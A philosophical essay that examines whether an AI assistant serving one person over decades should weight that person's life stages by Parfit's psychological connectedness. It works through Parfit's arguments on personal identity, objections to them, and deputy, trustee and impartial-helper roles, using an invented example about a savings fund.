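# Psychological connectedness instead of strict identity as the basis for aligning an AI to one person

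## What the proposal says and the terms it needs

An AI assistant that works for one person over many years has to act for someone whose wishes change. One proposal for handling this draws on the British philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that a person's identity over time matters less than the memories, intentions, beliefs and traits that link one part of a life to another. The assistant would give each period of the person's life a weight that increases with the number of these links between it and a chosen reference period.

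Suppose that Maria, at 30, plans to return to the mountain valley she comes from. She gives her assistant a standing instruction to put a tenth of everything she earns into a fund for buying land there, and it does so for twenty years. At 50 she lives abroad, seldom thinks of the valley, and would rather use the fund to open a bakery. At 70 she will probably want neither land nor a bakery, only a secure income. The assistant still has the instruction she gave at 30 and must decide what to do with the money.

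Maria is the assistant's principal, the person it acts for. Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the right aims. It is person-indexed when one particular person's values or interests determine those aims, rather than a group's values or interests or general norms. A stage is a person as they are during a short stretch of time, so Maria at 30 and Maria at 50 are different stages. "Past self" and "future self" refer to earlier and later stages.

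*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual assumption that a system aligned to one person acts to satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that most methods treat those preferences as static. Some changes in preference pose little problem for the assumption. If Maria gave up the valley because she learned that the land floods, the assistant could aim at what she would have wanted at 30 had she known. But suppose that at 50 she has learned nothing new that bears on the choice and simply cares about other things. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this genuine value change, and more information does not settle which Maria the assistant should serve.

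### Identity, connectedness and continuity

All these stages are the same woman in one sense of "same" but not in another. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, calls things qualitatively identical when they are exactly alike and numerically identical when they are one and the same thing. Two white billiard balls can be exactly alike and still be two balls. If someone paints one of them red, it looks different but is still the same ball. *Can you be selfish without a self?*, a set of Stanford lecture notes by Moore and Gottlieb, gives an example closer to Maria, in which a lecturer who converts to Catholicism before Thursday's class will be numerically the same person on Thursday but qualitatively a different one.

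Numerical identity is all or nothing. Maria is the same person at 30, 50 and 70, and no more Maria at one age than at another, so identity alone gives the assistant no reason to prefer one stage's wishes. Whether it gives a reason to treat the stages equally depends on what identity is.

Reductionism is the view that a person's persistence consists only in physical and psychological connections, with no further fact. Parfit compares persons with clubs. A club stops meeting, and some years later a few of its members start one with the same name and rules. If no rule or law settles whether this is the old club revived, the question has no answer, but anyone who knows what the members did knows everything there is to know. Non-reductionists think that persons are different, because each person is a soul or some other separate entity, or because identity is a further fact. Parfit argues for reductionism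 largely through imagined cases of surgery and duplication. The proposal relies on his conclusion because, if some further fact held fully between Maria at 30 and Maria at 70, the fading of her memories and plans would not change that fact, and it would be harder to see why fading should reduce the weight given to either stage.

Psychological connectedness does fade. It consists of direct links between two stages of a person. A memory links the stage that has it to the stage that had the experience, and an intention links the stage that forms it to the stage that carries it out. A belief, desire or character trait links two stages by lasting from one to the other. A person today may have thousands of such links to the same person yesterday, or only one. Parfit (1973) had already concluded in an earlier essay, *Later Selves and Moral Principles*, that the identity of people over time is all-or-nothing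 only in its logic, while "in its nature it has degrees".

Because connectedness has degrees, any line between enough and too little is partly a matter of choice. Parfit counts two stages as strongly connected when the number of direct links between them is at least half the number that hold, over every day, in the lives of nearly all actual people. He adds in a note that this rule would need expanding, since there are many ways to count links and some kinds should count for more than others. Links that are distinctive of a person deserve more weight. All English speakers remember how to speak English, so that memory does little to connect Maria at 50 to Maria at 30 in particular.

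Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. It can hold between stages of a life that share hardly any direct links, as three stages of Maria's life illustrate. Suppose that 1,000 direct links hold over an ordinary day, so that 500 are enough for strong connectedness.

- Between Maria at 30 and Maria at 34 there are 600 links. They are strongly connected.
- Between Maria at 34 and Maria at 38 there are also 600. They are strongly connected too.
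- Between Maria at 30 and Maria at 38 there are 360, because much of what she kept from 30 to 34 she has lost by 38, and many of the links between 34 and 38 concern things that came into her life after 30. These two stages are not strongly connected.

A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds between A and B and between B and C, it also holds between A and C. Numerical identity is transitive but strong connectedness is not, so Parfit concludes that identity over time cannot consist in strong connectedness. Continuity is transitive because two chains that share an end make one longer chain. Maria at 30 is continuous with Maria at 38 by way of Maria at 34, and the chain can extend to 70 in the same way. Parfit therefore holds that identity over time can consist in continuity, provided that the continuity has the right kind of cause and no other person is continuous with the earlier stage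 in the same way.

Parfit calls what matters Relation R, which is psychological connectedness and/or continuity with the right kind of cause. He argues that any cause will do, but this is relevant to cases like teleportation, not to Maria. He holds that connectedness and continuity both matter, but that connectedness is more important "both in theory and in practice". Barring some catastrophe, continuity links all the stages of Maria's adult life, so it distinguishes them no better than identity does. A scheme that needs to distinguish the stages must therefore rely on connectedness alone. Since Parfit thinks continuity matters too, a defender of the scheme has to explain why continuity should not give every stage some minimum weight.

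### The scheme and its two simplest rivals

The proposal can take the form of a sum. For each act *a* open to the assistant:

V(a) = Σₜ w(s,t) · uₜ(a)

Here *s* is the reference stage, the one from which the assistant measures connectedness. Choosing that stage is itself hard. The sum runs over the stages *t* of the principal's life. The connectedness weight w(s,t) is large when *t* has many direct links with *s* and small when it has few. The last term, uₜ(a), is how good the act is for stage *t*, or how good it is by *t*'s own standards. The assistant picks the act with the highest total. A graded target is an alignment target like this one, in which the stages of one person count to different degrees.

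"Good for *t*" and "good by *t*'s lights" differ in Maria's case. Buying the land now can hardly improve Maria's life at 30, because that part of her life is over. But by the lights of Maria at 30, buying the land is the best possible use of the fund. Past stages therefore count for almost nothing if the sum measures welfare, but they still count if it measures what each stage values.

Equal weighting, one of the two simplest rivals, sets every weight to 1. It reflects an old view of prudence that Parfit calls the Requirement of Equal Concern, which says that a rational person must care equally about every period of their future. He quotes the Victorian moralist Henry Sidgwick, who held that feelings a year from now should count as much as feelings in the next minute, provided one could forecast them equally well. An assistant that weights all stages equally may therefore give a pension less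 weight because Maria might die before she can draw it, but not because she will have little in common at 70 with the woman she is at 50. The requirement covers only a person's future, so giving Maria at 30 an equal share in a decision made when she is 50 takes a further step.

The other rival counts only the present stage, giving it a weight of 1 and every other stage a weight of 0. Some invented scores from 0 to 10 show how the schemes can give different results. Three stages represent Maria's life, at ages 30, 50 and 70, with Maria at 50 as the present and reference stage. Each score measures how good a use of the fund is by the standards of one stage. The graded column gives Maria at 30 and Maria at 70 a weight of 0.4 each.

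| Use of the fund | At 30 | At 50 | At 70 | Equal weighting | Present stage only | Graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the land | 10 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 2 | 7.6 |
| Open the bakery | 3 | 9 | 2 | 14 | 9 | 11.0 |
| Buy a pension | 4 | 5 | 10 | 19 | 5 | 10.6 |

Equal weighting favours the pension. The present stage favours the bakery, and so does the graded target, but only just. If the weight on Maria at 70 rises from 0.4 to 0.5, the bakery scores 11.2 and the pension 11.6, so the assistant buys the pension. The use of twenty years' savings would depend on a difference in weight that nobody could confidently infer from Maria's behaviour. Adding the table's scores also requires that a 9 from Maria at 50 and a 9 from Maria at 70 measure the same amount of good. All weighted sums need some such common scale, including equal weighting. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that even the values a person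 holds at one time always fit on a single scale.

Counting only the present stage is the easiest of these schemes to run, since only the present Maria can answer questions. It is also the closest to current practice, though the match is only approximate. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) describes today's methods as heavily reliant on short-term signals, such as conversation ratings and comparisons between pairs of answers, and objects that what users prefer in the moment may be a poor guide to what benefits them over time. That objection applies most strongly to an assistant that chases momentary satisfaction. Maria at 50 can care a good deal about being poor at 70, and an assistant that served her considered values would save money for that reason. But it could not give Maria at 70 any standing beyond the concern that Maria at 50 happens to have for her. Parfit says that people's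 later selves, like future generations, "have no vote" and that their interests need protection. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also warn that a system that optimises for a person's current preferences risks shifting or manipulating those preferences in undesirable ways.

### How far the proposal exists in print

The proposal combines ideas from philosophy and alignment research. It is not an established method, and no known paper defends it outright. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) describes the problem it addresses, listing the trade-off between a user's present and future selves as an open dilemma, including how an AI system should discount long-term well-being against present well-being. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues come closer to the proposal when they consider adding up preferences across the "time-slices" that make up a person. They leave open the difficult question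 of how to weight the time-slices, and object that such a sum ignores the practical unity that makes someone a person. They instead propose aligning the assistant with the normative ideal of a good assistant, which would help Maria's values grow and change in acceptable ways without steering them.

The most similar published proposal is *Eigenism* (Hendrycks, 2026). Hendrycks proposes that an agent should judge an outcome by multiplying each entity's wellbeing by that entity's connectedness to the agent's own pattern of memories, values and other information, then adding up the results. He cites Parfit for the idea that what matters in identity comes in degrees. He also describes views similar to the two simplest rivals. Egoism puts all the weight on the agent's currently running instance, and utilitarianism gives every sentient creature the same weight.

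Hendrycks uses similar arithmetic but answers a different question. His sum tells an agent what it has reason to care about for its own sake. If the agent is Maria's assistant, connectedness is measured from the assistant's own pattern, and Maria counts to the extent that she carries part of it, for instance through a history that only the two of them share. Treating Maria at 50 as the agent would bring the sum closer to the proposal. It would still include her family and friends alongside her later stages, though, and it would leave out Maria at 30, because his integral over time starts at the present. The paper therefore offers the proposal a formula and a related view, but no argument that one agent should apply such weights to another person's life.

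That missing argument bears on whether the target is justified. Parfit claims that it can be rational for a person to care less about a part of their own future when their links to it will be weaker. Because this only permits an attitude the person may take toward their own future, it does not follow that an assistant should care less on their behalf. Parfit also thought great imprudence morally wrong.

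Someone could accept the target and still doubt that it is coherent. If the reference stage moves forward as Maria ages, the weights change too, and an assistant that follows them might open the bakery when she is 50 and sell it at a loss when she is 60.

Even a justified and coherent target would be of little use if an assistant could not learn it. No record exists of Maria's direct psychological links, so the assistant has to infer them from her messages, her purchases and her answers to questions. It can ask how close she feels to the woman she was, but that may differ from how closely connected she is. The assistant's own conduct can also create some of the links it is trying to measure. If it had shown her photographs of the valley every week since she was 30, then at 50 she would probably remember more of that time and might still intend to go back.

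## Why Parfit held that identity is not what matters

An assistant has grounds to give Maria at 70 less weight than Maria at 50 only if something that comes in degrees makes a person's future matter to them. Identity has no degrees. Parfit therefore argues first that identity is not what matters, and then that concern for one's future may vary with connectedness. Accounts of his view often stop after the first part, but the proposal depends mainly on the second. The whole argument has five premises and two conclusions, at 4 and 7:

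1. A person's persistence consists only in physical and psychological connections (reductionism).
2. A person could stand to each of two later people in the relation that normally amounts to survival, and yet be neither of them.
3. Those two relations would contain everything that matters in survival.
4. So identity is not what matters in survival. Relation R (connectedness and/or continuity, with the right kind of cause) is.
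5. Connectedness holds to different degrees between the parts of an ordinary life.
6. A person can, without being irrational, attach less importance to an important relation where it is weaker.
7. So it is not irrational for a person to care less about parts of their future to which they are less connected.

In *The Unimportance of Identity*, Parfit uses "what matters in survival" to mean whatever gives a person a reason for special concern about their own future, whether that future will be good or bad. Many people would say the reason is simply that the future is theirs.

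### The Combined Spectrum

Parfit uses the Combined Spectrum to support reductionism by undermining an assumption most people make, that the question "Will that person be me?" always has a yes-or-no answer. On this assumption, if someone will be in pain tomorrow, either I will feel that pain or I will not.

Parfit imagines a range of operations on himself. At the near end, surgeons replace none of his cells. Further along, they replace more and more of them with cells less and less like his own, so the person who wakes up resembles him less in body and mind. At the far end, they destroy his whole body and make a replica of Greta Garbo. The person who wakes up is clearly Parfit at the near end and clearly someone else at the far end. If every operation in between also has a definite result, then somewhere in the range a few extra cells determine whether he or someone else wakes up.

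Parfit finds such a borderline hard to believe in, and says nobody could discover where it was. He illustrates the second point with a simpler range, the Physical Spectrum, in which exact duplicates replace his cells. Whoever woke up in any of these cases would be inclined to believe he was Parfit, so asking him would prove nothing. The Combined Spectrum is for readers who see no problem in the Physical Spectrum because they think a perfect copy of them would be them.

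Parfit concludes that in the middle cases the question has no answer, and that anyone who knew what the surgeons did and what the resulting person was like would know everything that had happened. This would be wrong if each person were a soul, or some other purely mental thing whose existence is all or nothing. He thinks such a view might have been true, but that there is no good evidence for it and some evidence against it. In *Personal Identity* (1971), his first essay on the subject, he admitted that he could not disprove the belief that these questions must have answers, only make it seem implausible. A reader who accepts that there could be a borderline no one can discover can therefore keep that belief. And even if identity has no sharp boundary, it could still matter, so Parfit needs a different case to show that it does not.

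### Fission

That case is fission, which Parfit took from the philosopher David Wiggins. In *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters*, a set of extracts from *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit begins with real surgery. To treat severe epilepsy, surgeons have cut the fibres that join the two upper hemispheres of the brain. One of them described the result as "two separate spheres of consciousness". In Parfit's simplified version of the tests that revealed this, a patient looks at a screen that is red on the left and blue on the right, and has to write down the only colour they can see. One hand writes "red" and the other writes "blue". Other people have survived strokes or injuries that completely disabled one hemisphere.

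Parfit then assumes that either half of his brain could support his whole mental life and that surgeons could transplant it. In the Single Case, one half of his brain is lost and the surgeons put the other half into a body just like his. He would survive this, since people survive with half a brain and would survive a whole-brain transplant. In the Double Case, the surgeons put one half into the body of each of his two identical brothers. Two people wake up, both with Parfit's character and seeming to remember his life.

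Parfit considers what happens to him if both transplants succeed. If he has not survived, then two successes amount to a failure, since either transplant alone would have saved him. If he is one of the two resulting people, something must make him that one, but the halves are exactly alike. If he is both, then two people who could live at opposite ends of the Earth and fight a duel are a single person, and if one shot the other, it would be unclear whether to call it murder or suicide. Parfit thinks the best description is that he is neither. Yet his relation to each of them is the same as it would have been in the Single Case, where only one transplant succeeds, and that case contained everything that matters. He compares regarding division as death to regarding a drug that doubles your years of life as death, except that in division the extra years run at the same time.

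Parfit assumes that whether a relation contains what matters depends on the relation itself and not on what happens to other people. The English philosopher Bernard Williams had placed a similar requirement on identity, and had also required that identity not depend on a trivial fact. Parfit argues that no plausible criterion of identity can meet both requirements. Suppose that one half of his brain is already in his brother Jack's body when a surgeon, in another wing of the hospital, drops the other half on a concrete floor. Parfit wakes up in Jack's body. If the surgeon had completed the second transplant, Parfit would have woken up in neither body, although nothing about the person in Jack's body would have been different. Someone who thinks that identity is what matters has to say that the surgeon saved Parfit's life by dropping half of his brain.

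Parfit grants that the operation will probably never be possible, because nobody could divide the lower brain without damaging it, but he regards this as a merely technical obstacle. Only the division of one consciousness into two streams might have been impossible in some deeper way, and that has already happened.

Fission strongly supports the claim that identity is not what matters, but gives less support to the claim that Relation R is. Each successor has half of Parfit's brain as well as his psychology, so the case cannot show which of the two matters. According to Parfit (1993), the philosopher Anthony Brueckner objected that Parfit needs to show that Relation R is what matters. In *The Unimportance of Identity*, Parfit concludes more broadly from fission that what matters is that at least one living person will be psychologically continuous with him and/or have enough of his brain.

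### The Branch-Line Case

To separate the psychology from the brain, Parfit imagines a machine called the Teletransporter. It records the state of every cell in his body, destroys the body, and sends the record to Mars, where another machine builds an exact Replica from new matter. In the Branch-Line Case, an improved scanner leaves his body intact but damages his heart. He has a few days to live on Earth, while his Replica on Mars can expect another forty years. They talk by two-way television, and the Replica promises to look after Parfit's children and finish his book.

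Parfit agrees that the Replica is someone else, since the man on Mars feels nothing when Parfit pinches himself. But he holds that being destroyed and replicated is about as good as ordinary survival. If so, psychological links can contain what matters even when they lack their normal cause. This case is less persuasive than fission because the reader must accept the death of the only brain they have ever had. Parfit (1987) wrote that, although he accepted reductionism, he would find this conclusion hard to believe if he were about to be destroyed and replicated.

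*Fission, sameness, and survival* raises the further difficulty that, on Parfit's own definitions, Relation R also holds across the branches, between the dying man and his Replica. Parfit's definition of continuity blocks the most obvious argument for this. In a note to his 1971 essay, he required each chain of links to run in one direction in time, but a chain between the two men would run back to the scan and then forward again. The proposal does not depend on settling this question, because Maria's life has no branches and she keeps the same brain throughout.

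### Objections from Lewis, Johnston and the animalists

The American philosopher David Lewis agreed with Parfit that psychological continuity and connectedness are what matters, but he thought that identity could matter as well. He treated a person as a whole made up of stages. On this view, fission involves two people from the start, who share all their stages until the operation. One of them, C1, dies soon afterwards, and the other, C2, lives for many years. A shared stage has Relation R to C2's later stages, and they all belong to C2. So two stages have Relation R to each other exactly when they belong to the same person.

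Parfit replied in *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters* that C2 is the wrong person. C1 wants to survive, and Relation R holds between his present stage and stages far in the future, but those later stages belong to C2. If Relation R is what matters, C1 has what matters even though he has no future.

Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, answered that C1 cannot want his own survival in particular. The shared stage does the thinking for both men, so neither can then have a wish that the other lacks. The most ordinary wish they can have is a plural one, either "let at least one of us survive" or "let all of us survive". The second, stronger wish fails for both. But C2 plainly has what matters in survival, so Lewis concludes that the first, weaker wish is the important one, and it comes true for both C1 and C2. He concedes that neither plural wish is perfectly commonsensical.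 This weakens his defence of common sense, since someone who wants to survive does not ordinarily mean that they or someone else should survive.

Even if Lewis is right here, the proposal is barely weakened. He and Parfit agree about the importance of Relation R, and Parfit thinks fission reveals the less important difference between that relation and identity. For Parfit, the more important difference is that identity is all or nothing while connectedness varies in degree, which is true in every actual life. Lewis had allowed for degrees "in principle", with cases such as Methuselah in mind, where the links become so weak that survival is in doubt. Parfit replies that the links also weaken in normal lives, though to a lesser extent.

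Mark Johnston, another critic, doubts that odd cases can overturn people's ordinary concern for their own future. Nobody has ever divided into two people, so a person could go on caring about their future because it is theirs and make an exception if surgery ever makes division possible. Parfit defends imaginary cases on the grounds that they reveal what people already believe about their actual lives. This explains why the cases are worth studying, but it does not show that an exception for fission would be unreasonable.

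Parfit also has an argument that does not require fission. He argues that if identity just consists in certain other facts, only those other facts can matter. He illustrates this with a patient who will never regain consciousness but whose heart is still beating. The patient's being alive just consists in the working of the heart and other organs. If their working has no value in itself, calling the patient "alive" cannot give it value. Johnston calls this an Argument from Below and answers with an Argument from Above, in which the higher-level fact may matter and give importance to the facts that make it up. Maria's memories and plans would then matter because they are part of what makes her one person over time. Since she is as fully the same person at 70 as at 50, the weakening of her psychological links over those years would be no reason to care less.

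Johnston also argues that Parfit's reasoning would imply that nothing matters, if everything consists in the behaviour of fundamental particles and no particle matters in itself. Parfit replies that he has a closer, partly conceptual relation in mind. Someone who knew all the facts about a person's psychological and physical continuity, and who understood the concept of a person, could work out the facts about identity. Nobody could work out all the relevant facts about a person from the movements of particles in that way. This reply deals with the charge of nihilism but does not refute the Argument from Above. Parfit thinks that anyone who accepts that argument gives language more importance than reality. A defender of Johnston can answer that people value a person's continued life, and that their concern has nothing to do with the word for it.

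Animalists hold that each of us is a human animal. Many can reject the fission argument at the Single Case, because half a brain is not an animal and so the patient does not go where the half-brain goes. For readers who think that a person lasts exactly as long as their body, Parfit offers another case, in which he is partly paralysed and his identical twin is dying of a brain disease. Surgeons could graft Parfit's head onto his brother's healthy body. On the bodily view, the person who woke up would be the brother, wrongly convinced that he was Parfit. Parfit thinks he should accept the operation anyway. If he were sure of surviving it, he would regard the new torso and limbs as one more transplant, and the supposed loss of identity consists only in getting them.

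An animalist can agree, but then identity as animalists define it is not what matters. An animalist who would refuse the operation because they think concern should follow the body is also consistent. But in that case psychological links have no special importance, and there is no reason to weight the stages of Maria's life by them.

Parfit responds to others who tie identity to the brain by describing two ways of replacing all his defective brain cells with sound copies. In the first, surgeons perform a hundred operations, each time removing a hundredth of the brain and inserting its replacement. In the second, they remove the whole brain before inserting any replacements. Both procedures leave the same new cells in the same places, supporting the same memories. On the brain-based view, he survives the first procedure but not the second. Parfit cannot believe that so much depends on the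 order in which the surgeons work.

### From identity to degrees of concern

Someone who accepts that identity is not what matters still has to decide what reason, if any, they have to care about their own future. The extreme claim is that they have no reason for special concern if reductionism is true, while the moderate claim is that Relation R gives them a reason.

Some opponents of reductionism have used the extreme claim against it. The eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler thought that on John Locke's account of identity, our present selves would have no interest in what happens to us tomorrow. Richard Swinburne, a contemporary philosopher of religion, claims that if identity were nothing more than the various continuities, we should not mind whether we live or die. Parfit (1982), in *Personal Identity and Rationality*, replies that the continuities look trivial only beside the further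 fact that these writers believe in, as the moon looks faint by day. Without links of memory and intention, nobody could act, plan or even think. This reply makes the moderate claim reasonable but does not prove it. Parfit comes close to the extreme claim about one kind of concern, which people feel when they dread a pain or look forward to a pleasure. He suspects that this concern rests on an illusion about identity and may have no ground.

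One reply to the extreme claim is that concern for one's own future is basic and needs no ground. People do not dread tomorrow's operation because of a theory of identity, so a change of theory should not remove their reason to dread it. Parfit's example of a man who cares especially about future Tuesdays shows that this cannot be the whole answer. The man would choose severe pain on any other day over mild pain on a Tuesday, and his preference is irrational even if it is as basic as a preference can be. Ordinary concern for one's future is far less arbitrary than that, so the reply keeps some force against the extreme claim. It gives no support to equal concern, however. If concern needs no ground, a person whose concern fades as the links fade needs no ground either. (Christine Korsgaard defends concern for one's future in another way, from the unity a person needs in order to act.)

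The moderate claim does not by itself imply that concern may vary. Parfit rejects the argument that identity matters less than we thought because it involves less than we thought. Identity may have mattered more than enough before, so it could still matter more than anything else. A general reduction in its importance would also apply equally to Maria's next year and her old age.

Parfit relies on the fact that connectedness has degrees. People think friendship, complicity and relevance matter less when they hold to a lesser degree, and nobody calls this irrational. He says that to block the argument, a defender of equal concern must claim that it is always irrational to think an important relation matters less because it holds to a lesser degree, and he doubts that anyone could honestly believe this. But the defender does not need such a broad claim. They could accept what Parfit says about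 friendship and hold that survival is an exception, though they would then have to explain why.

The most natural explanation for why a person should care equally about all the parts of their future is that all those parts are equally theirs. Parfit calls this a truism and compares it to the claim that all of a man's relatives are equally his relatives. In one sense of the word, that includes his children, his distant cousins and, given evolution, the birds outside his window, but it doesn't entitle them all to equal shares of his estate. Parfit holds that the truism about a person's future would be deep enough to support equal concern if identity were a further fact, but is too superficial to do so under reductionism.

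This pattern of concern differs from ordinary impatience because a person cares less about the distant future when fewer links reach it, not because it is distant. Parfit thinks his links to himself in five minutes are not significantly closer than his links to himself in five days, and may be no closer than those to himself in five years, though they are closer than those to himself in fifty years. He says that weaker links do not make saving for old age any less in a person's interest, because that interest covers their whole life equally. But he challenges the view that it is irrational to act against that interest.

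Parfit defends only the claim that it is not irrational to think a weaker relation less important, which he distinguishes from the claim that rationality requires people to think so. Some relations have thresholds above which a person may reasonably ignore differences of degree, and he allows that actual lives may always contain enough connectedness for equal concern to be rational. A person would have to regard the relation as less significant only if hardly any links remained. Maria at 50 may therefore give her life at 70 a weight of either 0.4 or 1, and the argument does not favour either.

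Continuity further weakens the case for fading weights. Parfit defines it as having no degrees, so any part of Maria's concern that rests on it has no reason to be weaker for her life at 70 than at 51. He already ranked connectedness above continuity in his 1971 essay, but he admitted there that for human lives this needed more argument than he had space for. He supported the ranking with imaginary beings who reproduce by dividing. Such a being is as close to its immediate offspring as a person is to themselves tomorrow, and as distant from its remote descendants as a person is from a great-great-grandson. Few people are that distant from themselves in old age. Parfit adds that even if he was wrong about the ranking, what matters still has degrees, because connectedness is part of what matters and has degrees.

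### Accepting only part of the argument

A reader who believes in souls, or in some other further fact, will reject the argument's first premise and can keep equal weighting. Doubts about fission weaken the argument less than one might expect. In *Personal Identity and Rationality*, Parfit grants for the sake of argument that identity matters more than anything else, then points out that identity over time just consists in continuity and connectedness, and that connectedness has degrees. Someone who accepts reductionism and the comparison with friendship can therefore reach the second conclusion without deciding what happens when a person divides. But a reader who is convinced by fission and thinks that only continuity matters ends up close to equal weighting.

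Even if a reader accepts every step, the argument covers only what Maria may rationally feel about her own future. It doesn't establish how much weight to give Maria at 30, which Parfit approached through the promises of earlier selves, or how other people should treat her. Parfit thought that his view of identity also had large consequences for morality. But Steuwer (2020) holds in *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters* that an account of what matters for concern about one's own future has no such implications for moral theory. If Steuwer is right, Maria may care less about being poor at 70 without reducing anyone else's duty to her at that age.

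## Whether an assistant should copy a person's concern for their own future

Maria is permitted to care less about her old age, but that does not automatically permit her assistant to care less about it too. Similarly, her right to give away her savings does not let her bank give them away for her. Something about the assistant's relationship to Maria would have to give it the same permission.

People who look after someone do not usually care less when that person loses psychological connections to their earlier self. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* gives the example of a mother who visits her son every day and talks to him while he is in a permanent vegetative state. He no longer has any memories or plans that connect him with the boy she raised, but she treats him as much as her son as before.

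### Deputy, trustee and impartial helper

A deputy does what the principal would do for herself if she had the time and skill, so it adopts her concern for her future. If Maria at 50 gives her life at 70 a weight of 0.4, the deputy does too. If she cares equally about every year she has left, the deputy gives each year a weight of 1.

The role of deputy supports the proposal better than any other role, but not fully, because a deputy would weigh Maria's future by how much she cares about it rather than by how psychologically connected she is to her future self. Maria may have little in common with the woman she will be at 70 and still want to save a lot, perhaps because she watched her mother grow old in poverty. A deputy would then save a lot for her. An assistant that calculated the weight from her fading memories and plans would save less than she wants, because it would treat her as indifferent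 to her future when she isn't.

A deputy that copies Maria's concern for her future also copies her mistakes. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit calls the view that a rational person may discount the parts of their future to which they are less connected the Revised Theory. On this theory, a person is still irrational if their discount rate is too steep. Parfit admits that the theory needs to explain what makes a rate too steep, but he doesn't explain it. A deputy that follows the theory therefore cannot tell how steep Maria's rate can be before it should stop copying her.

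A trustee owes care to every stage of Maria's life. Someone who manages money for two sisters must not favour one because the person who set up the trust felt closer to her. In the same way, a trustee gives Maria at 70 a weight of 1, however few psychological links she has to Maria at 50.

An impartial helper treats Maria at 70 as one more person the decision affects. It gives her a weight of 1, but it gives everyone else the same weight, including people Maria has never met, so it is no longer aligned to Maria in particular.

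The invented scores for Maria's fund show how the roles differ. Suppose the scores measure how well off each use of the fund would leave her, so Maria at 30 is left out of the calculation. Suppose also that the bakery would bring benefits worth 6 to neighbours who need work, and that Maria at 50 gives those benefits no weight.

| Role | Weight on Maria at 50 | Weight on Maria at 70 | Weight on neighbours | Land | Bakery | Pension |
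|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deputy | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 3.6 | 9.8 | 9.0 |
| Trustee | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 11 | 15 |
| Impartial helper | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 17 | 15 |

The deputy and the impartial helper both open the bakery, the deputy because Maria at 50 cares less about her old age, and the helper because the neighbours need the work. Only the deputy gives less weight to Maria's interests at 70, and it would stop doing so if Maria herself did.

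### Imprudence as a moral wrong

Parfit thought that people who neglect their old age can still be criticized. *Personal Identity and Rationality* describes a young man who expects to have little in common with himself in old age, and so spends money that would have done him more good later, when he will be poorer. He knowingly acts against his own interests, but on the revised view that alone does not make him irrational. Calling him imprudent is not much of a criticism either. Parfit points out that people normally call an imprudent person a fool, which is a charge of irrationality. Without that charge, "imprudent" only describes him, just as "unchaste" is only a description to people who see nothing wrong with unchastity.

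Parfit therefore proposes that morality should cover what the theory of rationality no longer covers, and that great imprudence is morally wrong. Bernard Williams remarked in his London Review of Books review that feckless readers who hoped the book would free them from prudence would be disappointed.

Parfit suggests two grounds for the moral claim. The first is impartial beneficence. A person who takes a small benefit now in exchange for a larger burden in old age increases total suffering, and the fact that the suffering will be their own does not excuse this. The second is special obligation. People have particular duties to their parents, children, pupils, patients and clients, and Parfit thinks a person's relation to their future self could create similar duties.

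Parfit's example is a boy who starts to smoke, hardly caring that he may suffer for it fifty years later. The boy regards the old man he will become much as he regards his friends' aged parents. Parfit thinks this similarity makes it easier to see that the boy is acting wrongly, because it would plainly be wrong to impose the risk of a painful early death on somebody else's father.

As Maria's links to her life at 70 weaken, she has less self-interested reason to look after that part of her life. But Maria at 70 also becomes more like another person, and the rules about treating other people apply to her more clearly. Even a deputy has to respect those rules. An accountant, for example, may not help a client cheat her elderly mother just because the client does not care about her mother. If Maria at 70 is distant enough to count as a third party, the assistant has to protect her as it would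 any third party.

How much protection Maria's later self gets depends on which moral rules apply. Ordinary morality is much stricter about harming strangers than about failing to give them money. Smoking harms the later self, whereas opening a bakery instead of buying a pension only leaves her with less. If Maria at 70 were simply a stranger, Maria at 50 might do her no wrong by spending the whole fund. Parfit's two grounds protect her more than a rule against harm would, because beneficence counts a loss whatever caused it, and duties to parents or clients often include providing for them. The comparison with clients suits an assistant especially well because its job is to act for someone, and if each stage of Maria's life is a client, the assistant is in effect a trustee.

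Parfit also considered whether the moral claim would justify forcing people to act in their own interests. He left the question open in 1982, but two years later he answered that the claim strengthens the case for doing so. People who are merely being irrational can reply that this is their own affair, but nobody has a right to do something seriously wrong. He added that the familiar objections remain just as strong, because it is better for people to learn from their own mistakes and harder for others to know that they are mistakes. The second objection is serious for an assistant that has to infer from incomplete records what Maria will need in twenty years. Parfit's argument therefore gives an assistant good reason to take Maria's old age seriously when advising her, and a weaker reason to overrule her.

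### Whether the stages of a life are like separate people

Parfit's moral conclusions depend partly on seeing the rough divisions within a life as somewhat like the divisions between lives. If that is right, principles of distributive justice could apply within Maria's life. An assistant might then give Maria at 70 a weight above 1 if that would be the poorest stage of her life.

Steuwer argues that this comparison fails even if Parfit is right that identity is not what matters. Continuity links all the stages of a life, so they look like separate units only to someone who thinks connectedness is more important than continuity. Parfit argues for the importance of connectedness by pointing out that people want to keep their memories and certain character traits, and to have some overall unity in their plans. Steuwer replies that someone can want to avoid a change and still care about the person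 who has undergone it. Parents want their children to be happy and successful, but they do not love them less if they turn out to be neither.

Steuwer applies the distinction between continuity and connectedness to Alzheimer's disease, which can leave a person continuous with their earlier self while destroying many of the direct psychological links. Suppose someone learns that they will develop the disease and then be tortured. If concern for one's own future depended on connectedness, the torture should trouble them less than if they were going to stay healthy, but Steuwer sees no reason why it should.

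In another of his cases, a young woman from a working-class family is deciding whether to go to university, and expects it to change her a good deal. If weaker psychological links call for less concern, she should discount whatever the graduate would gain, so university would be worthwhile only if its benefits were very large. Parfit can answer that she is free to ignore the discount. But an assistant that derives its weights from a formula would apply it every time. It would discount the benefits of education, parenthood or recovery from an addiction according to how much each would change its principal, even when she hopes for the change.

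The philosopher David Shoemaker defends connectedness against a related objection about self-improvement. He says that someone who sets out to become a better person remains strongly connected to their earlier self through the intention to improve. Steuwer accepts this for deliberate improvement but points out that people also improve without meaning to. A couple may foresee that having a child will make them more responsible but have the child for other reasons.

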